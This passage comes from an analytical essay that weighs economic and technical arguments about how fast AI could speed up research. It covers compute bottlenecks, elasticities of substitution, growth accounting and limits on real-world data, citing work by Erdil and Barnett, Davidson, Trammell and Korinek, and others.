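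The proposal begins with AI that does research about 100 times as fast as humans but is not superintelligent. In a year or two, the AI researchers do 100 to 200 years of work on software that simulates living things, and use a few months of real experiments to correct its errors. They then design cells that grow into small creatures like fruit flies, which can double in number every few days. The creatures combine, through something like metamorphosis, into large robots that AI controls remotely.

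A thousand creatures weighing a milligram each have a total mass of one gram. If that mass doubles every two days, it reaches a billion tonnes after about 100 days, enough for ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. By this calculation, a workforce the size of humanity could exist within one to two years of automated research.

The arithmetic is correct, but half of the billion tonnes would have to grow in the last two days, which would require at least half a billion tonnes of feed ready in the right places. Critics in the same discussions raise more basic problems. Metamorphosis changes the body of one animal, and they know of no case in which it merges millions of animals into one. Larger and more sophisticated organisms also tend to reproduce more slowly. Faults in an engineered organism may take weeks or months to appear, so each test would take much longer than the flies' two-day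 doubling time.

The proponent answers that good simulations would find most faults without anyone having to wait for the organism to grow. That assumes an ability far beyond present biology. McCarty points out that the only way to learn whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a particular plant gene is to try it. Fruit flies show that living matter can multiply very quickly, but their growth rate is not evidence that anyone could design a useful robot, which is the difficult part of the proposal.

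### How capable the AI would have to be

The physical route differs most from the software-first view if it can begin with human-level AI. Its supporters make different assumptions about whether it can.

| | AI at the start | Who does the physical work | Role of the software loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | As good as people at all the work of research | AI systems, with very few tasks left to people | Helpful but not necessary |
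| Amodei | Better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | People or laboratory robots under AI direction | Probably running, but with limited effect on other sciences |
| Davidson and colleagues, on chips | Able to do the thinking of all AI and chip researchers | People in existing factories | Already running, but perhaps too weak to accelerate alone |
| Engineered organisms | Near human ability, but about 100 times as fast | People at first, then the organisms | Not necessary |

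AI of ordinary professional ability could run the cycle of planning, testing and sharing results, and would probably achieve the modest gains from coordination. Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires more capable AI. He argues that rare talent produces the discoveries that matter, so many average researchers would not be enough. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks of AI, again defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The compressed century therefore depends on AI well above the level of a typical scientist, but not strictly on AI improving itself, since human researchers with more chips might be able to build such a system.

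Some readers thought Amodei had underestimated how much AI could speed up research. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only slightly better than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, with no reason why progress should stop there. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had written in a footnote to the essay that AI would probably keep improving itself, but that other limits would make the effect on science smaller than people imagine.

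Amodei's two claims about intelligence are consistent only if its benefits level off not far above the level of the best human scientists. The benefits have to be large up to that level for AI to make key discoveries ten times as often, and small soon after, or further improvements in software would matter a great deal. Experiments take time, which is a good reason to expect some levelling off but does not establish where it begins. If the benefits continue well beyond human ability, a laboratory would gain more from waiting for better AI, and the case for starting with software looks stronger.

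A laboratory programme would probably use AI that earlier AI had helped develop. According to Anthropic's figures, AI was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. A physical route without a software explosion is therefore more plausible than one without any AI-driven improvement in software.

There is still a reason to begin experiments early even if much better AI is on the way. McCarty doubts that biologists could make full use of a superintelligence today, because they lack the high-quality data it would need. Laboratories that spent the intervening years measuring how cells change over time would have some of that data ready when the better AI arrived.

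## The case for broad automation and capital deepening

In their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI would add more to economic growth by doing ordinary work, such as processing insurance claims, running warehouses and building houses, than by doing research, both before and after it overtakes people at every task. They reason that research explains little of past growth, and that a researcher's whole job is so hard to automate that AI able to do it could already do most other jobs. They call the result of this broad automation a "general automation explosion".

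Proponents of broad automation accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they claim the same AI would add more if its owners could use it anywhere in the economy.

### What research has added to growth

From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. Capital deepening supplied about half of that growth, and total factor productivity about 0.8 percentage points. To estimate the contribution of research, Erdil and Barnett start from an official US estimate that research financed by private firms added 0.2 points a year. They add another 0.2 points for public research, which makes up about a quarter of US research spending, because an academic study credited it with a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity. The total of 0.4 points is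 half the growth in total factor productivity but only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. They attribute much of the rest to better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and about $1 trillion in private research. Capital deepening accounts for 50% of productivity growth and private research for 10%, which is about the same five-to-one ratio.

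Erdil and Barnett then compare the output elasticities of labour and research. An input's output elasticity, which is different from the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States it is about 0.6, which they estimate is roughly five times the figure for research. So 10% more labour would raise output by nearly 6%, while 10% more research would raise it by a little over 1%. Even if research causes all growth in total factor productivity, as some economists assume, they calculate that its elasticity is only about 0.3.

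This comparison favours broad automation if AI workers are plentiful enough to do everybody's job, but it favours research while they are scarce. Epoch AI notes that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. If research has a fifth of the effect on output with a twentieth of the labour, an extra worker there adds about four times as much output as one elsewhere. Part of that advantage comes from laboratory equipment, and the benefits can take many years to arrive. Even so, a government that cared only about total output would have a good reason to put the first AI workers into research.

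A company might still choose differently, because it keeps only part of the value of its research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company whose new treatment helps a competitor develop a better one. The first company earns nothing from that improvement, which economists call a spillover. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn most of their revenue from work unrelated to research. Their argument is sound as an account of where private firms will deploy AI, but it doesn't show that research is worth less to society.

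Spillovers also weaken the comparison with spending. The official figure of 0.2 points for private research counts only the benefits to other firms, because the accounts include the investor's own return elsewhere. Companies set research budgets by what they expect to earn themselves, so there is no strong reason for their spending to match a figure that excludes those earnings.

### Investment that research brings about

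Growth accounting attributes the effect of better capital to investment, not to the technical progress behind it, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains. If researchers invent a better machine tool and factories buy it, the accounts credit much of the gain to capital. Some of the capital deepening in Erdil and Barnett's figures is therefore a result of research.

Growth economists routinely adjust their estimates of a new technology's effect on output to include the investment that follows. Suppose the technology raises output by 1% with the same workers and machines. If people keep investing the same share of their income, the capital stock will eventually grow by 1% too. If capital earns 40% of income, that adds another 0.4% to output. The extra output pays for more investment, which adds 0.16%, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ..., which approaches 1/0.6, or about 1.67%.

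The correction is to divide technology's contribution by labour's share of income. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) uses this method because firms buy less capital when technology slows, and the usual accounts would attribute part of the resulting slowdown to investment. The paper measures capital's separate contribution by how much the capital stock has grown relative to output.

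With a labour share of 0.6, the correction raises Erdil and Barnett's estimate of the contribution of research from 0.4 to about 0.67 percentage points, or from about 20% to about 35% of the growth in labour productivity.

This method reduces capital's estimated contribution to growth by more than it increases that of research. The economist Charles Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, uses the same method for the United States from 1948 to 2013, when output per hour grew by 2.5% a year. Total factor productivity accounts for 2.0 points of that and capital for only 0.1. Capital contributed more in some periods, including 0.5 of the 1.6 points of annual growth between 1973 and 1990. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital has grown about 0.4% a year faster than output since 1987. Its separate contribution is therefore around 0.3 points, compared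 with 0.9 in the usual accounts.

Two smaller adjustments to the research figure nearly cancel out. The first adds the returns that companies earn on their own research, which the accounts count as capital deepening and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at 0.1 points a year. The second lowers the estimate for public research, which came from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). The paper identified every major change in research funding at five US agencies since the Second World War and tracked productivity afterwards. Increases in non-defence funding led to clearly higher productivity after 8 to 15 years, but there was little sign of such an effect from defence research. In December 2025 Fieldhouse and Mertens reduced public research's share of growth in total factor productivity from a quarter to a fifth. With both changes, research contributes about 0.7 points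 a year, or 37% of the growth in labour productivity.

The return on public research is still very uncertain. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that non-defence public research has returned 140 to 210% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed a spillover return of only 10% in its 2012 note, reasoning that much public research has no commercial purpose.

Erdil and Barnett's 20% therefore understates how much past growth research caused, but their broader claim still holds because more than half of that growth had other causes. The correction also does not reduce the amount of equipment needed. About 0.27 of the 0.67 points now attributed to research came only because firms bought more capital. If investment could not keep up with a sudden burst of discoveries, that part of the benefit would come late.

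### What a whole research job involves

Although AI is good at mathematics, coding and analysing data, research may not be among the first jobs it takes over. Erdil and Barnett examined the work of medical scientists using O*NET, a US survey that lists the tasks in each occupation and scores their importance out of 100. They judged that AI could do six of 14 tasks by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work such as writing reports or code. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks.

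| Task of a medical scientist | Importance | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handle toxic materials safely | 92 | No |
| Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
| Write and publish journal articles | 75 | Yes |
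| Investigate the causes and spread of disease | 73 | No |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No |

For 12 research occupations, including this one, they had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort tasks into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need physical presence. The results again suggested that much of research consists of physical work and long, complicated projects. A system that could do all of it, they argue, could already do many jobs that are more routine, so automation would spread through ordinary work before it took over science.

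The labels are the weak point of this analysis, because they are guesses by two authors with a position to defend and by a language model. Nobody observed scientists at work or tested an AI system on the tasks. Several labels are debatable. Planning a study requires judgement and knowledge of the laboratory but no manual work, and neither does much of tracing how a disease spreads. Relabelling those two tasks as abstract reasoning would raise its total from six to eight of 14. The emphasis on the top five tasks also exaggerates the pattern. When tasks are weighted by importance, abstract reasoning covers 40% of the job, only slightly less than the 43% from a simple count.

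*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a study that found scientists and researchers to be the most exposed to language models of 11 occupational groups, followed by technologists. Exposure measures how much of a job language models could affect, while Erdil and Barnett ask what it would take to do the whole job, so the two findings are compatible.

But AI can speed up research without doing all of it. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI takes on only the non-physical work, and scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. A centralised biology programme could therefore speed up before robots can use microscopes or AI replaces workers outside research, such as shop assistants and estate agents,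 though its reliance on human technicians would limit how far.

The gap between reasoning and "agency", the ability to carry out long tasks independently, has also become less of an obstacle since the essay appeared, now that OpenAI's agents finish many short research tasks unaided. This progress has been mostly in research on code, which rarely involves the physical tasks Erdil and Barnett list.

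### Automating production and automating research

We can't use past growth to determine what would happen if machines could replace workers, because in the past they mostly could not. In the earlier pump factory example, doubling the machines raised output by only about 23%, because the staff stayed the same. If the new machines could also do the staff's work, the factory could double all its inputs and produce twice as much. The case for broad automation therefore rests less on capital's historical share of growth than on machines becoming able to do workers' jobs.

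Trammell and Korinek review economic models of broad automation. In the simplest, machines can do any job, including making more machines, so output grows as quickly as the machines can copy themselves. If technology also makes each machine better at building others, growth accelerates, so the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

Their more cautious version allows for land and other natural resources, which can't be manufactured. It uses the same calculation as the correction to growth accounting. Today capital earns about a third of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year eventually produces growth of about 1.5% a year in output per worker. If machines did all the work and natural resources earned 5% of income, capital would earn the other 95%. The same 1% annual improvement in technology would then bring enough investment to produce growth of 20% a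 year (1/0.05), more than ten times as fast.

They get a less certain result when AI takes over research but people still do all the other work. Higher output can pay for more AI researchers, but whether this loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research effort (r), as it does for software. An influential estimate for the whole US economy puts r at about one third, far below the threshold of 1. The loop would therefore fade unless the human population kept growing. With population growth of 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

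Those are long-run rates. Before the economy settled to them, research could surge for years until diminishing returns slowed it. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

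The value of one third may also be too low for AI. Human research teams have had to recruit less able people as they grew, whereas a company can run many copies of its best system. An estimate that removes this effect puts r at about 0.6, still below 1. Returns also differ greatly between fields, and the figure for semiconductors may be as high as 5. Some models cap growth, however, because many experiments must run in sequence, or because companies invest less in an invention if a better one will soon replace it.

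Automated production thus affects growth more reliably than automated research, which supports Erdil and Barnett. However, this result assumes that machines are close substitutes for workers across the economy. AI that could do most office work but no plumbing or nursing would not meet that condition. In another model that Trammell and Korinek review, output depends on every task, and people still do the tasks that machines cannot. Automation then helps by freeing people to concentrate on the remaining tasks, and growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of those tasks each year. Broad automation therefore has its own bottlenecks until it is nearly complete, which is the same kind of objection that Erdil and Barnett raise to a speed-up in software alone.

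Machines could multiply quickly if they could replace people in making capital goods, such as robots, factories and power stations, even if haircuts and childcare still needed human workers. Automating the production of capital goods would be a much larger project than a research programme, but much smaller than automating every job.

Trammell and Korinek also suggest an order of events that Erdil and Barnett reject, in which automated research comes first and brings forward the date when machines can do all other work. A surge that would otherwise have faded could then lead to permanently faster growth. Production would still drive most of the growth in the end, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

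### Why research might still come first

Critics of the essay have given several reasons to expect research to be automated early. The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where human salaries are high, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees. Research also tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to perform well consistently. And AI research needs few licences or approvals.

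These reasons are strongest for research on code. Testing a bad idea for an algorithm wastes some computing time, but testing a bad idea in biology can take months of laboratory work, and nobody can test a drug on patients without permission. The replies therefore support the view that software comes first more than the view that rapid research could run through centralised physical experiments.

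Another reply is that share of economic output is the wrong measure of importance. A country that automated chip design, cyber defence and weapons research could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals while its GDP hardly changed, and competition might push governments to automate those fields first. GDP also understates the value of some discoveries, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than the revenue from selling it. Erdil and Barnett could accept all this and still be right about growth, but which activity adds most to GDP matters less to anyone concerned with who will control new technologies.

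Critics also doubt that research's contribution will stay as limited as it has been, partly because that limit reflects a scarcity of researchers. It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate a scientist, who can then do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Cheap AI researchers would remove that limit, and the effect could be much larger than in the past. Erdil and Barnett anticipate this objection, arguing that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research work without causing an explosion. That is some evidence of bottlenecks, but people still did the remaining work in every case, so it is weak evidence about AI that could do all the thinking. It is better evidence against expecting a great deal from AI that does only part of it.

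In discussion of the essay, Barnett clarified that its claim concerns explicit research, not technological progress in general. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of non-researchers, both to run experiments and to put the results into use. The claim is that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating all other labour. Limiting the claim to explicit research makes it easier to defend but also narrows the disagreement. If AI planned a programme of protein experiments and robots built the laboratory, made the chemicals and delivered the supplies, Barnett would count most of the robots' work as broad automation. Someone who favours the physical route could describe the same programme as a success for centralised research. They would still disagree about how much of that supporting work a programme would need beyond what the existing economy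 can already supply.

### Growth forecasts and the evidence so far

Erdil and Barnett suggest that broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) are optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable expectation. In the scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 only in the extreme case, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. In that case, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

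If AI were automating ordinary jobs before AI research, employment and productivity should show signs of it by now. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve looked for these signs in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), which they mostly completed in June 2026. They found that investment in data centres had risen sharply and more firms were using AI, but most still used it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity appeared small. By contrast, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has already made a noticeable difference to AI research.

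This order of events is awkward for the essay but doesn't refute it. Erdil and Barnett predicted that automation would transform a large part of the workforce before AI fully took over research, which hasn't happened yet. Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new technology, whereas AI developers can use their own tools as soon as they finish them.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that research on software can advance far ahead of everything else. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast from late November, Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will improve its own software by many orders of magnitude within three years without more chips or new real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

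## Whether software progress can continue without more chips or new real-world data

Erdil's forecast is about software that improves using the chips and data its developers already have. If progress stalls under those conditions, someone has to do physical work before AI improves much further. Developers would have to turn to chip designers and chip factories if they lacked computing power, or to laboratories or ordinary workplaces if they lacked data.

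### The ceiling with fixed chips

AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments on computers, so they need computing power as well as thought. Erdil and Barnett suspect computing power matters a great deal. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each by a factor of three to four a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that we can't infer from this how far thinking could replace experiments.

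Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs using a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. If K and L both start at 1, so does F.

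Erdil and Barnett's figure for σ is 0.7, which makes the inner exponents −3/7 and the outer one −7/3. With equal weights and fixed compute, F = (½ + ½L^(−3/7))^(−7/3). As labour grows, the term containing L shrinks towards zero, and F approaches 2^(7/3), or about 5. A thousand times as much labour multiplies research effort by 4.5, and a million times as much multiplies it by 5.0. In general the ceiling is γ^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is very sensitive to both γ and σ.

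| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if compute has a third of the weight | Half | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | About 20,000 | 512 | 38 |
| 1 or more | None | None | None |

The right-hand column may be the most realistic, because Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. But raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.9 matters far more than any plausible change in the weights.

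The ceiling limits the speed of progress but not the total. Research would continue at up to five times its old pace, then slow as ideas got harder to find. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, growth would return to its original rate once software had become five times as efficient if λ and β are both 1, or about nine times as efficient with their own values for λ and β. Both results fit Epoch AI's claim that the speed-up would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

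Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for software progress to accelerate without limit. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided r by three. If σ is below 1, no amount of AI labour is enough unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. That is unlikely, and if it were true, human researchers could have started the same acceleration without AI.

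### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software explosion, but doubts that an elasticity from manufacturing applies to AI research. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply ceilings from 2 to 100. Many of the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times.

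These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that replacing a staff of typical researchers with the same number of the company's best would make progress six times as fast. If they are right, an improvement within the human range would be enough to exceed a fivefold ceiling. This is only a guess from a small sample, but unlike the manufacturing figure, it concerns AI research.

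Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have most of. That can take a factory years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise AI research within days or weeks. It might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve models in ways that need little computing power. This assumes that such methods exist, because thinking faster would only help AI find them sooner.

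Davidson's most important reply is that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as software improves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and also test twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow together, so the fixed stock of chips no longer caps progress.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the largest models use the same chips. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, which has reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run. This is decent evidence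 against a strict limit, although individual companies may have kept running as many of these experiments by buying more chips.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He expects the exact value within that range to matter little until AI has multiplied research labour about 100,000 times. But in the formula it already matters at a thousandfold increase, which speeds up research about 32 times if σ is 1 and only 10 times if it is 0.83.

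He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. That would be five years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden's later forecast assumes no ceiling.

### Evidence from AI companies

The history of AI also counts against a low elasticity. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour at the frontier grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two inputs matter equally today and σ is 0.7, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that it accounted for 98 or 99% of the influence on progress, and hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing. A low elasticity also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has risen.

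This argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way. Companies would then have to spend more and more on chips to keep running the same number of these experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how much more compute per employee a company used when compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a company minimises its costs, that response measures σ.

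| What labour is combined with | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for poor data | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.66 | Labour can replace compute |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.42 | Labour can hardly replace experiments at all |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

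The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more computation that its share of spending rose, as happens when buyers can replace one input with another. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of frontier models, which rose because those models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If the largest model becomes ten times as big while the price of computation halves, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

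Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer. That favours the second version, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu took a single reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The ratio itself is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

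### Progress without larger training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

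So a developer can reach the frontier without the largest training runs. But Anthropic was not working with a fixed supply of chips, and the size of the finished run is a poor guide to how many experiments came before it. The disclosure weakens the case that training compute is a bottleneck much more than the case that experimental compute is.

Some algorithms may also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If developers find an algorithm and then train much larger models with it, the measured gain partly reflects the extra compute. Estimates of r based on that gain will be too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed.

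*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3 times. When the new algorithms are tested at the old scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain is only 2.5 times.

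Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because companies probably compare models every few months, before training runs have grown much. An earlier Forethought article said the effect might halve r and so plausibly prevent an explosion. Even the smaller correction in the invented example could be decisive. It reduces efficiency growth by about a quarter, which would lower Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9. But their estimate already includes a deduction for the discoveries that larger hardware makes possible, so subtracting the full quarter might count some of the effect twice.

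### Whether AI can learn what it can't check

More chips would not make up for a lack of information about the world. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that developers have no way to let it practise most things inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Automated researchers would keep raising scores on tests they can run easily, while abilities that depend on feedback from the world would improve much less.

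Programming is unusual because the written record contains the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Algorithms that learn more from each example don't help with a job if the record contains no relevant examples.

Simulation could substitute for new real-world data, but Reed doubts that AI could tell whether a simulated skill was real. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. Some information also does not exist until people act. For example, a company can't simulate customers to find out what they will pay for a new product, because they have not yet decided.

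In a 2026 reply to such data objections, Forethought distinguishes what a trained model knows from how it learns. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced models that mastered each game. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Automated researchers could therefore develop a much better learning method on digital tasks, check that it transfers between very different tasks, and then apply it to real work with modest amounts of data.

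Reed anticipates this answer and objects that researchers can't choose the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. The precedents partly support Forethought, since both methods transferred. But each needed plentiful data or practice in its new field, and the method Forethought has in mind would have to work with little of either. Language models currently learn from 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever encounters, and Forethought is unsure how much training efficiency has improved on this measure.

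Forethought argues that developers have all the real-world feedback they need for the software loop, because the job they want AI to learn is AI research, which happens in their own offices. It expects two problems to slow the loop. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, developers can no longer improve training data by collecting expert work, so AI has to produce better examples itself. AI also has to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which it learned the old ones.

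Forethought reasons that both problems make every later step harder by about the same proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and six weeks, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

The arithmetic is right only if the handicap stays constant. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, each doubling of software takes 97% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by just over 3% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought's reply is convincing if r is well above 1, but much less so if r is close to 1. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few records of how good researchers choose what to try.

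After a software explosion, AI would still have to learn to do other work. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job within four months. It expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although companies may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage.

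Such recordings would teach AI how people already do a job. They would help a laboratory robot handle samples, but they wouldn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has performed. A superhuman learner would need fewer of those results but would still need some, and this is the strongest argument that the physical route is unavoidable.

Reed's remedy is to deploy AI throughout the economy, which makes sense for skills that depend on customers or voters. That reasoning does not extend to science, because a single laboratory can test whether a protein sticks to a virus, and the result does not depend on anyone's preferences. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, at great expense. A centralised research programme would be one way of doing this.

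### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Theory alone is unlikely to settle whether software progress can continue without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the software loop, notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves that bottleneck to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

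The survey would probably provide little information about the ceiling. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 38% if σ is 0.7 and by 41% if σ is 1, a difference no manager could judge. With a hundred times as much labour, the difference would be clear, because research would be 3.7 times as fast if σ is 0.7 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. Only AI labour makes an increase of that size affordable, so the second proposal is both cheaper and more informative than hiring people.

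Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. They also suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. Companies could probably do this with tests they already run.

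There are still few direct results. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and make a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, as they assume, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

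They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point, based on Anthropic staff reporting that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort only about one and a half times. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold, but they also expect the effect per point to be growing.

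OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently believed that extra AI labour was worth more than extra experiments. However, the starting share may have been tiny, and the choice shows only that labour was still worth adding in mid-2026, when AI did far less of the research than it would in a software explosion.

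## How much AI can shorten physical and biological experiments

If AI took over the thinking in physical research, some parts of each project would speed up far more than others.

| Part of a project | Examples | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Designing a protein, interpreting results | More AI researchers, or faster ones |
| Preparing | Copying DNA, building a test battery, recruiting patients | Robots, spare equipment, better scheduling |
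| Waiting on nature | Cells dividing, a battery wearing out, a patient recovering | A different test or a faster-growing organism |
| Measuring | Imaging cells, sequencing DNA | Better instruments |
| Gaining approval | A regulator's review of a new drug | Better applications, more reviewers, different rules |

### The ceiling on a single project

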